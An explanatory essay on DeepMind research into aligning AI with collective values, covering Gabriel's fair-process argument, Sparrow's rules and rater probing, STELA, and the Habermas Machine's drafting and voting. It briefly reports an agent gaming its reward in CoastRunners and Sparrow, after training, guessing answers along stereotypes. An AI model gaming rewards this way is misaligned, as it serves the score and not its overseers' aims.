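# Google DeepMind's work on collective value input, from Gabriel's fair principles to the Habermas Machine

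## Gabriel's case for fair principles over preferences

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with chosen human aims, values or principles. *Desired behaviors* cites the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute issued in 2017, as an early use of the word. People disagree about values, and three separate pieces of research at Google DeepMind bear on how to handle that disagreement. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that AI should follow principles chosen by a fair process. The makers of Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot, paid people to judge its answers against written rules. The Habermas Machine (2024) drafted statements that small groups could jointly endorse on policy questions.

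A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, but this alone does not make it follow instructions or avoid abuse. Developers therefore add fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular task, and usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people paid to judge the model's answers, called raters, compare responses and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how people would score a new text, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The raters' judgements therefore affect the answers other people receive. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that raters have far too much unexamined latitude. For example, a rater who puts calming an anxious patient first may prefer a different answer from one who puts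 candour first, and the data record only which answer was chosen.

### Why values cannot simply be loaded later

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part (how to get values into a machine reliably) and a normative part (which values to put there). He argues against what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can solve the technical part first and then load whatever values they like.

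His main reason is that training methods may favour some moral theories over others. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward over time. Act utilitarianism also maximises a quantity, since it holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Rights don't fit this structure because they forbid doing certain things to a person even for a larger total benefit, and Gabriel doubts that designers can guarantee respect for such limits in a system built to optimise. Kantian and contractualist theories are even harder to build in, since an agent would have to understand what a reason is and test it.

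Designers also cannot avoid the normative question by having machines learn values from people. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour to include in the data, and whether to leave out the clearly unethical. People's behaviour also does not prove what they ought to do.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2020 Gabriel could say that most artificial agents were far from able to handle reasons, but language models now discuss reasons fluently. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model critiques and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. It has become much easier to state values to a machine, though not to make it follow them reliably. The rest of the argument still holds, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) applies it to Constitutional AI by asking which principles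 go into the constitution.

### Six things an assistant could follow

Gabriel compares six possible targets for alignment. They diverge, for example, when a man who has asked an AI assistant to help him stop gambling later asks it for the best odds on a football match.

If the assistant follows *instructions*, it gives him the odds. Gabriel worries that an AI with this target will take instructions too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an agent trained to maximise its score in the game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

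An assistant that follows *expressed intentions* works out what the man means by his words. Gabriel reports that most researchers want at least that much. It does not help here, because the man has expressed two conflicting intentions and following expressed intentions gives the assistant no way to rank them. Intentions can also be misinformed, irrational or cruel.

*Revealed preferences* are the ones a person's behaviour shows. They are appealing because the data are available, economists have studied them for decades, and an assistant could respond to them in real time without waiting for instructions. But an assistant that followed them would still show betting odds to a man who had gambled for years and only recently stopped, because his record consists mostly of betting. It is also hard to infer his goals from that record, since many different goals fit the same behaviour. He may love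 risk, misjudge his chances or be addicted.

Gabriel has three moral objections to aligning AI with people's preferences. First, people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a habit of heavily discounting the future. Second, they have preferences about other people, such as how their neighbours should conduct their sex lives, and some simply want others to suffer. An AI system that automatically counted these preferences would restrict or injure the people they are about. Third, preferences adapt to deprivation. Gabriel takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have known only misfortune may come to accept it and hope for little, so an assistant that learned from their requests would keep offering them little.

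The assistant could instead follow the man's *informed preferences*, meaning what he would want if he were rational and had the facts. If he saw his total losses, he might well not bet. But on David Hume's view of reason, a person can have all the facts and plan well in pursuit of any goal, so the gambler may still choose the thrill.

The man's *interests* are what is objectively good for him: health, security, relationships and autonomy. An assistant aligned with these interests would probably withhold the odds and steer him towards help. Gabriel prefers this target to the earlier ones because people disagree less about the ingredients of a good life than about what reason requires. It is still incomplete, because something can be in a person's interest, as theft sometimes is, without the person being entitled to it. The man's interests alone also don't determine how much weight his partner's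 claim on the rent money deserves.

The remaining target is *values*, meaning that the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel prefers this target because a principle, a general standard for how AI should act, can combine a person's wishes with limits on them. John Stuart Mill's harm principle would let the man do as he likes until he harms someone else, so what the assistant should do depends on whose money he is betting. A principle that gave priority to commitments people make in calmer moments would have the assistant hold him to his first request. Both principles are respectable, but they give different answers, and the second half of Gabriel's paper is about who should choose between them and how.

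### From the true theory to a fair process

Gabriel gives two reasons against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into AI. First, every leading theory, at least in the Western tradition, either has implications that almost nobody can accept or leaves too much undecided. Second, even someone who had found the correct theory could not count on convincing everyone else. Here he relies on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who claimed that reasonable people will go on holding different views about value, a condition Rawls called reasonable pluralism. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who have reasonable grounds for rejecting it. So Gabriel asks instead whether, without moral agreement, there is a fair way to decide what principles AI should follow.

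The question rests on the moral premise that people are free and equal. Gabriel offers three procedures that follow from this premise, but someone who rejects it will not consider them neutral.

The first approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on the same principles by people who hold them for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's best candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and he cites justifications from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the rights with the widest support give an AI system little guidance about what to pursue. A right against violence, for example, only rules out certain acts. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. A 2019 review of 84 published codes of AI ethics found convergence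 on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but deep differences over what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another procedure is Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or what position they will occupy, so nobody can favour themselves. Gabriel expects them to want safe systems, a ban on actions that benefit nobody and, more tentatively, human control. They might also demand that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off, a very exacting standard on a global scale. Gabriel's difficulty is that the choosers need to know what kind of AI the principles are for. They would pick different principles for a personal assistant, a service that a company runs for its customers and a system that allocates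 welfare, and in 2020 nobody could say which kind was coming.

The last option is to combine people's views by a social choice rule, a method for turning individual rankings into one collective choice. Suppose three voters rank three principles as follows:

- voter 1: A, then B, then C
- voter 2: B, then C, then A
- voter 3: C, then A, then B

Three people can rank three options so that two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority rule then gives no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can accept every possible set of individual rankings, always produce a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Any procedure, including the voting step inside the Habermas Machine, has to give up at least one of these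 conditions. Gabriel is more favourable to democratic discussion and voting on general principles than to continuously adding up everyone's wishes, because a vote can make a principle legitimate as well as sensible. He admits that this approach leaves open who gets a vote, whether individuals or states, and in what forum.

He does not choose among the three and thinks they could be combined. He proposes instead five tests for any process:

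- *Procedurally fair*: it gives no party an arbitrary advantage.
- *Concrete*: it produces detailed guidance.
- *Stable*: people can go on living with the resulting principles.
- *Comprehensive*: it leaves few gaps.
- *Inclusive*: it takes in the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate.

Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices as normal and ours may be doing the same. This warning is in tension with the test of stability. In a society with a shared moral blind spot, a process that passed all five tests would produce principles that were fair, detailed and lasting but still contained the blind spot.

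### The veil of ignorance as an experiment

Three years later, Gabriel and colleagues tested one of the procedures, the veil of ignorance, with real people. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were computer bots, which the researchers presented as human in most of the studies. Some fields had many trees and others few, and an AI assistant would add to the harvest. Participants chose whether the assistant's principle would be to help the players who started out most disadvantaged or to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those already in rich fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

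The set-up also tested an old dispute between Rawls, who had predicted that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, and the economist John Harsanyi, who had predicted they would favour the largest overall return.

In the first study (239 people), the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though the sample was so small that the plausible range ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The effect was smaller in larger studies. The odds were 2.6 times as high among 890 people, and 2.2 times as high among 891 who played the harvest as a live video game. They were 4.5 times as high among 253 people who knew that the others were bots. The effect disappeared in the fifth study, where 235 people saw bar charts of the outcomes labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of a description in words.

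Weidinger and colleagues then gave everyone a new field at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The informative answers are from people who would now lose money by repeating their choice. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil stuck with that principle, against 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. For the maximising principle, the rates were similar, at 29% and 33%. This is some evidence of the stability Gabriel's test requires, at least over the few minutes the task lasted.

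The paper attributes these effects to reasoning about fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by one statistical measure, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and less for politics. That contrast deserves some caution because participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just picked the option labelled as helping the disadvantaged has an obvious reason to mention fairness.

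The result is encouraging for the veil of ignorance as a procedure for choosing principles, but the test was narrow. Participants chose between two principles for sharing out a harvest, and the three main studies recruited only UK residents. The researchers want tests of hybrid principles, of settings such as health care, and of other cultures. Rawls imagined that everyone behind the veil would reach the same conclusion, but a minority here still chose to maximise. A society that used the method would therefore need some rule for turning split choices into one decision, which brings back Arrow's problem.

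### The 2025 restatement

Gabriel returned to the argument in 2025 in *A Matter of Principle?*, written with Geoffrey Keeling. The paper argues that two standards then in wide use are incomplete: that AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the gambler's case, for example, helpfulness favours giving him the odds and harmlessness favours refusing, but the second standard does not rank the two or mention his partner.

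Their deeper objection is that neither standard adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system's behavior to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. The 2020 paper focused mostly on the defects of each target in a relationship between one person and one machine. In the restatement, they begin with everyone who has a claim on how the system behaves, and argue that the proper target of alignment is the principles that fair processes produce. Gabriel (2025), presenting the work at Oxford that January as leader of DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, said that such principles would vary with context. That answers the worry about what kind of AI the choosers have in mind, because a medical system and a personal assistant can have different principles, each with its own justification.

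*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on the 2020 paper, draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On that view, giving each person one vote could be unfair if a decision ruins some voters and barely affects others.

Gabriel has since moved further towards deliberation. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss a proposal that AI should reason by approximating the agreements people would reach, with shortcuts where full reasoning is too demanding. They favour a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, and think it could be used both to identify principles and to guide an AI system's own moral reasoning. The agreements in the proposal are hypothetical. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that Jürgen Habermas,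 the German philosopher after whom DeepMind named its later system, insisted on actual argument among the people affected, and that language models still simulate such argument poorly on contested ethical questions.

### Objections

Defenders of preference-based alignment can accept all three of Gabriel's objections and respond by filtering preferences, discounting the malicious ones and correcting the misinformed ones. Gabriel cites Stuart Armstrong's 2019 agenda for building a utility function from a person's preferences as work in this direction. Gabriel replies that a filter needs a standard for what to discard, and observed behaviour does not contain one. *Justice After Identity* likewise treats preferences as evidence about alignment but denies that they are its final standard. I would add, in the defenders' favour, that Gabriel's own processes still use preferences.

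Each ends with people choosing something, and Weidinger and colleagues describe what their experiment elicited as preferences. The remaining disagreement is over which preferences should carry authority: those people reveal on a betting site at midnight, or those they state about a general rule before they know how it will affect them.

Razeghi (2026) accepts principles but argues, in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, citing findings that in a substantial portion of preference-labelling data the principles conflict or favour neither answer. Nearly everyone could endorse both "respect autonomy" and "prevent harm" and still disagree about the gambler. If so, a fair process for choosing principles leaves much of the power with whoever interprets them, whether a rater or the model itself, which is a serious problem for Gabriel's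 test of concreteness.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests a remedy that reverses the overlapping consensus. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, it looks for agreement on what to do in a case among people who don't share a principle. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate difficult cases from them, and people who had started from different principles would judge those cases. The model could then treat the judgments they shared as fixed points and reason from them by analogy. Gabriel's account does not rule this out, and it would supply some of the detail that his human-rights proposal lacks.

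Agreement can also hide conflicts of value. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts should stay visible in deliberation and that AI systems should not smooth them over. Gabriel has a partial answer, since people in an overlapping consensus keep their differing values and need to agree only on principles for one subject. But the gambler's assistant must still either give the odds or withhold them, and a user who sees only the reply doesn't learn about the dispute behind it.

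Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask what reason a dissenter has to accept a controversial output. There are two kinds of reason: the system is likely to be right, as a surgeon is, or the output came from a legitimate procedure, as an election result does. They argue that RLHF supplies neither, because nobody can independently check the answers to contested moral questions and raters do not know what policy their judgements will produce. This supports Gabriel's account of the problem, but it also sets a demanding standard for his solution. On one account of legitimacy they consider, a procedure fails if even one affected person has no good reason to accept it. Many theorists also require deliberation, but the participants in the veil experiments chose alone.

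The remaining doubt is whether Gabriel's argument carries over to companies. Rawls wrote about states, and Gabriel acknowledges that his three procedures come from theories of the state and that human rights chiefly govern relations between states and individuals. An AI assistant, however, is usually a company's product. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, complains that separating a normative from a technical part of alignment provides no framework for deciding which values should guide AI. That is too harsh on the 2020 paper as a whole, since most of its second half is about how to decide. LaCroix is more convincing in asking for whom a system is aligned. Developers and companies may have different interests from the people their system affects, and the system can serve its makers very well at those people's expense.

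Gabriel has replied to the general worry in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He argues that norms of justice apply to AI that helps run a society's basic institutions, so it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and attend to the worst-off. This is persuasive for software that informs parole or welfare decisions, but less clearly so for an assistant that a gambler subscribes to monthly and can cancel. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs standing institutions through which affected communities can contest a system's objectives. Gabriel's five tests apply to a process that someone has already agreed to hold, and none of them covers who could require a company to hold one.

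## Sparrow's written rules for human raters

Sparrow was a research chatbot that answered factual questions and could search Google. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained it to be helpful, correct and harmless, as they describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They adapted these goals from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers had chosen "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were simple and memorable. *Desired behaviors* calls that justification circular. Glaese and colleagues replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

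Goals this broad leave each rater to decide what counts as harm, so the researchers divided them into 23 short rules. Each rule had to make sense on its own so that a rater could learn it quickly. One is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another is "Do not offer financial advice", with a note that general questions about investment are fine. A third forbids claiming to have "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs".

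### Two tasks for raters

In one task, a rater read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next replies, usually four. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the rater then picked the next one. If a reply came with a quotation from the web, the rater also judged whether the quotation supported it. The researchers gathered nearly 50,000 comparisons this way.

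The other task was adversarial probing. A rater received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations. Assigning a rule let them direct raters to problems they would otherwise overlook. Raters told only to look for harm rarely thought to ask for financial advice, even though their instructions listed it.

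Raters could skip distressing rules without penalty, and the researchers limited the data they gathered on the most unpleasant ones. They collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings but only 517 for the rule against threats.

### From judgements to a reply

DeepMind trained two reward models on this data. The preference model gives each reply a single score representing raters in general, whereas the Habermas Machine's reward model predicts how each individual would rank the options. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed that rule.

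Glaese and colleagues used both models to train Sparrow on conversations in which it wrote both sides. The reward for each of its replies was the preference score plus the average rule score, minus small penalties for length and large ones for bad formatting.

They used the models again when Sparrow answered a question. It drafted eight replies, four directly and four from search results, and sent the one with the highest score on this formula:

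score = e^R / (e^R + e^avg) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

R is the reply's preference score and avg is the average preference score, so the first factor is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the n rule scores, r₁ to rₙ, each the estimated probability that the reply follows a particular rule.

Suppose there are only two rules. Reply X scores 1 above average on preference, which gives a first factor of 0.73. Its rule scores are 0.9 and 0.4, whose geometric mean is 0.6, so its total is 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.44. Reply Y is average on preference, which gives a first factor of 0.5. It scores 0.95 on both rules, so its total is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Sparrow sends Y, although raters would probably like X better.

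The protection weakens as the number of rules grows. With 23 rules, a reply that scores 0.01 on one of them and 1 on all the others still has a geometric mean of 0.82. If it is as well liked as X, its total is 0.60, which beats an average reply that follows every rule perfectly. The formula also weights all rules equally, so needless repetition counts as much as a threat. Glaese and colleagues point out that developers can change the weights later without collecting new judgements, but someone would have to choose the weights.

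### What the tests found

In the 2022 tests, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations. The tests covered 18 of the rules, leaving out the four on helpfulness and a general rule against harm. Training reduced violations of most rules, but not of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers attributed this to having too little data on sensitive rules and to how easily Sparrow found web pages that supported bad advice or a stereotype. They also suspected that many raters in the preference task had never worked with the rules and were unknowingly picking replies that broke them. Consistent with this, when they trained a model on preferences alone, raters liked its replies much more but it broke the rules more often. This is evidence for Gabriel's view that preferences need principles to limit them.

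To test whether specific rules were worthwhile, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot and had two raters check each one against each rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule against harmful statements.

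Specific rules also made violations easier to predict. A classifier given individual rules reached an AUC of 0.85, or 0.81 with half the training data, compared with 0.77 for one that learned only whether a conversation was safe or unsafe. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen rule-breaking conversation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers also differed in technical design, so the rules may not account for the whole gap.

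Some biases appear only across many replies. A chatbot could follow the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns with Winogender, which tests, for example, whether a model can work out if "she" refers to a mechanic or a customer. The bias score is the gap in accuracy between questions whose right answer fits a stereotype and those whose right answer contradicts it. It rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. In another test, accuracy on questions whose right answer was "I don't know" fell from 87% to 65%. The trained model guessed more often, and its wrong guesses tended to follow stereotypes.

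### Who wrote the rules and who applied them

The researchers wrote the rules themselves, with advice from domain and legal experts. They took the harm rules mostly from published research on harmful language and the helpfulness rules from mistakes they had seen the chatbot make. For conspiracy theories they relied on the Wikipedia article. Gabriel, a co-author, helped curate the rules. The rules meet his test of concreteness better than his test of inclusiveness.

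The rules also leave gaps, as the researchers acknowledge. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters probed for harm in general, they found a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. The gambler who asks for betting odds would be another hard case. None of the rules mentions gambling. The rule about addressing users' queries favours giving him the odds, and only the general harm rule might count against it.

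The raters came from an online crowd-working platform. All lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, which most British adults do not have. Among them, 81% were white, 54% were women and 12% were 55 or older. They decided what counted as breaking the rules but had no say in the wording. They often disagreed about whether subtle rules, such as the one on microaggressions, had been broken.

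The researchers had the same difficulty. In one conversation, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One author thought the reply assumed that the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it did not, and another author then noticed that Sparrow had described itself as "clearly not a male", as if it had some other gender. It took several people several rounds to judge one short exchange against rules they had written themselves, while most raters worked alone.

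Glaese and colleagues say that future rules will need input from users and affected groups for chatbots to be legitimate. They add that developers could use the method to enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. They therefore think it is necessary to settle who controls the rules, whether the people affected share that control, and whether those people can see which rules are in force.

### Asking other people for the rules

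Inviting more people to take part does not settle who has control. In *Power to the People?* (2022), which Gabriel also co-authored, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", where organisers call a weak exercise participation or use people's voices to support aims they have already chosen. One of the paper's positive examples is a project in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the recordings with companies and kept control of any technology built from them. Sparrow's raters had no such power, because they were paid to do set tasks. Birhane and colleagues also say that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

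DeepMind researchers tried to involve people earlier in the process. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The participants discussed sample chatbot conversations and explained what was wrong with the replies. Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. When a participant said a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, they wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged duplicates to get 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against the participants' words.

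Bergman and colleagues then sorted the rules by theme, along with three sets that developers wrote for Sparrow, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set that falls under five of the ten themes.

| Theme | Sparrow | Claude | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 37.5% | 30.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest | 20.8% | 15.9% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Helpful | 16.7% | 4.9% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
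| Humble | 4.2% | 4.9% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Impartial | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 21.3% |

The participants cared most about impartial, helpful and suitably modest answers, and they wanted sources and context. One called an answer about the digital divide only "partly correct" because it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

The study's design probably explains part of the contrast. The researchers had removed the most toxic conversations to protect participants, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against threats and abuse. They did ask the first focus group from each community which themes were missing, and used the answers when preparing conversations for the second. But the study concentrated on harmful speech towards these communities, and subjects such as AI systems seeking power, which appear in Claude's rules, never came up.

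Bergman and colleagues say that the process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. Participants did not write the rules or have to agree on them. Some of the rules would be hard for raters to apply. Under one, the chatbot should give several perspectives on social and political issues but make clear when the facts strongly favour one side, so the rater must know the facts. The researchers left open whether community rules prevent harm better than developers' rules do.

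Focus groups are also slow, and a Duke University team has tried to gather principles from many more people at once. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) start from the reasons people write down for their choices. In one example, a user typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and a rater preferred the longer of two polite replies. A model given only that choice might infer that people like detail. But the rater chose the longer reply because the other one sounded dismissive for asking the user to rephrase the message in English.

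Their method uses a language model to turn such reasons into general principles, groups similar ones and summarises each group. It then keeps the principles that best predict people's choices. Because people rarely mention dangers that a chatbot already avoids, the researchers add principles from a survey that asked people directly how AI should behave.

The researchers compared the resulting ten principles with ten that an older method had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The older list was easy to beat, since it consisted almost entirely of advice on style, such as using clear paragraphs. Another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, showed no significant preference for those on either list. The lists did lead to different behaviour when the researchers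 trained a small model on each and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 11% of the replies from the model trained on the new list, against 37% for the other.

The people whose reasons and survey answers went into the new list never saw or approved it. Bell and colleagues therefore call its principles candidates, and say developers should have the people concerned discuss and ratify them before use.

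### Rules and raters for Gemini

Google's public documents on its Gemini models disclose little about who the raters are or how the company chooses its rules. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists six kinds of content the models must not produce, including hate speech, harassment and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Sparrow's rule forbade all medical advice. Google also wants the models to give multiple perspectives where no consensus exists, much as the STELA participants asked, but the report's safety sections do not mention any public consultation.

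People still compare replies, and a reward model learns from their choices. Google also uses a language model it calls a Critic to grade replies against written rubrics, so a model now does some of the checking that Sparrow's raters did. Policy experts provide some of the guidelines for automated tests for unsafe replies, and Gemini writes others, which people then review. The report's safety sections do not reproduce the rubrics or describe the raters.

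Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" among the model's training materials. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers to that card for safety policies and reports results from automated evaluations. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions both automated and human evaluations, and names Google's own AI principles and policies as the standard.

The public can respond through user feedback, which Google seeks after launch and uses to improve its models and products, according to its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, an internal body, decides whether to release a model.

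## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Participants in the Habermas Machine write their own views on a question of British public policy, whereas Sparrow's raters judged answers against rules that other people had written. The system uses the participants' views to draft a group statement, a short text meant to express what they can jointly endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, drew on Habermas's view that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions, with everyone free to speak and nobody coerced. They modelled the system on a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept.

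### One round of deliberation

A round takes about 15 minutes and covers one question, usually with a group of five. *Habermas Machine*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, describes a session from the study's supplementary materials on whether voting should be compulsory.

Each participant first had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions averaged 65 words, and most gave a position and a reason for it. The system then drafted statements from the group's opinions, usually four at a time. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and, regardless of their own view, how good its argument was. They then ranked all the statements, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

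In the compulsory-voting session, the winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsion but was mainly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. A human mediator might well add an idea in the same way, but it means that a group statement can contain the model's ideas as well as the group's. The participants' only safeguard is that they can criticise the text and vote on it.

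Each person then wrote a private critique of the winning statement, and the system used the critiques, the original opinions and that statement to draft revised statements. In this session the revisions changed only minor details, and one participant had stopped taking part. People then rated and ranked the revised statements, chose between the first winner and the revised winner, and answered a short survey. By the end, four of the five thought the government should not fine people for not voting, and the fifth still disagreed.

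This session also tested four versions of the system. The complete system wrote the first winning statement, but a version without the simulated election described below wrote the winning revision.

### Drafting and prediction

The Habermas Machine uses two language models and a simulated election to write a group statement. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind released in 2022. The larger model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and writes 16 candidate statements. The smaller one has 1.4 billion and predicts how each member of the group would rank those candidates. The system then runs the election with the predicted rankings and selects the winner. To give participants four statements to vote on, it repeats the whole process four times, generating 64 candidates in total.

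The training data came from earlier runs of the same procedure, in which 2,473 participants in 578 groups discussed 1,630 questions. The researchers fine-tuned the larger model on its own earlier statements that participants had rated highly for quality, and used no examples by professional mediators. According to the LessWrong post, they did this three times, with new participants judging each version's output.

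The smaller model is a reward model. Unlike Sparrow's preference model, it takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and scores the statement for that person. In the second phase it also takes the person's critique. With five people and 16 candidates, the model produces 80 scores, and sorting each person's 16 scores gives their predicted ranking of the statements.

To train it, Tessler and colleagues broke participants' real rankings into pairs, so that a ranking of four statements gives six comparisons. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores and that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls the backbone of reward modelling. If r(X) and r(Y) are one person's scores for statements X and Y, then:

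probability that the person prefers X to Y = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

If X scores 2 and Y scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers X is 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they chose X and 1.31 if they chose Y. Over many comparisons, this pushes the scores towards values that fit people's choices. Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

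A small model can predict people's rankings because the task is narrow. It did this better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model that had no training on the task.

### Counting the votes

The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a social choice rule that compares statements two at a time. The participants' own votes go through the same count. Suppose five people rank three statements:

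- two people: A, then B, then C
- two people: C, then B, then A
- one person: B, then A, then C

B wins because it beats each rival by 3 to 2. Three people prefer B to A (the two who put C first and the one who put B first), and three prefer B to C. If only first choices counted, B would come last with one. B is also the only statement that nobody ranks last, which makes it a sensible choice for a mediator.

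Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose seven people vote as follows:

- three people: A, then B, then C
- two people: B, then C, then A
- two people: C, then A, then B

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the majorities form a cycle. The Schulze method looks for chains of victories leading from one statement to another and measures each chain by its weakest victory. A reaches C through B, and both victories in that chain have five votes. C beats A directly with only four votes, so A's chain is stronger and A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and therefore wins, because it beats B with five votes and B's only chain to A depends on C's four-vote victory.

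However, C would have beaten A in a contest between just the two. The method therefore violates one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, because people's rankings of B affected the choice between A and C. It also cannot settle every cycle without a tie-break. When five people each rank three statements and the majority preferences form a cycle, at least two statements always tie for first place.

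The LessWrong post gives two reasons for choosing this method. One is that near-copies of a statement do not split the vote, which matters when a single model writes all 16 candidates from the same opinions. Suppose three of five people favour the same compromise, but the candidates include three slightly different wordings of it. Each of the three puts a different wording first, and the other two people put a rival statement first. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes to one for each wording. Under the Schulze method, the rival loses to each wording by 3 to 2, so one of the wordings wins. This works as long as everyone ranks the copies next to one another.

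The second reason is resistance to strategic voting, which was a weakness of the system's predecessor.

### Why the designers gave up adding scores

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that also wrote 16 candidate statements and predicted each person's response to them, but had no critique phase. Groups of four or five people wrote opinions and then rated the resulting statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

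The earlier system chose among its candidates with a social welfare function, a formula that combines individual scores into one score for the group. The researchers could make this function utilitarian, so that it averaged the scores, or Rawlsian, so that it used only the lowest. The Bernoulli-Nash function, which multiplies the scores together, falls between these two. The table shows how the three functions would treat two statements in a group of five.

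| Statement | Five people's scores | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 2,401 | 1 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 5 |

The utilitarian function picks X, and the other two pick Y because X leaves one person out.

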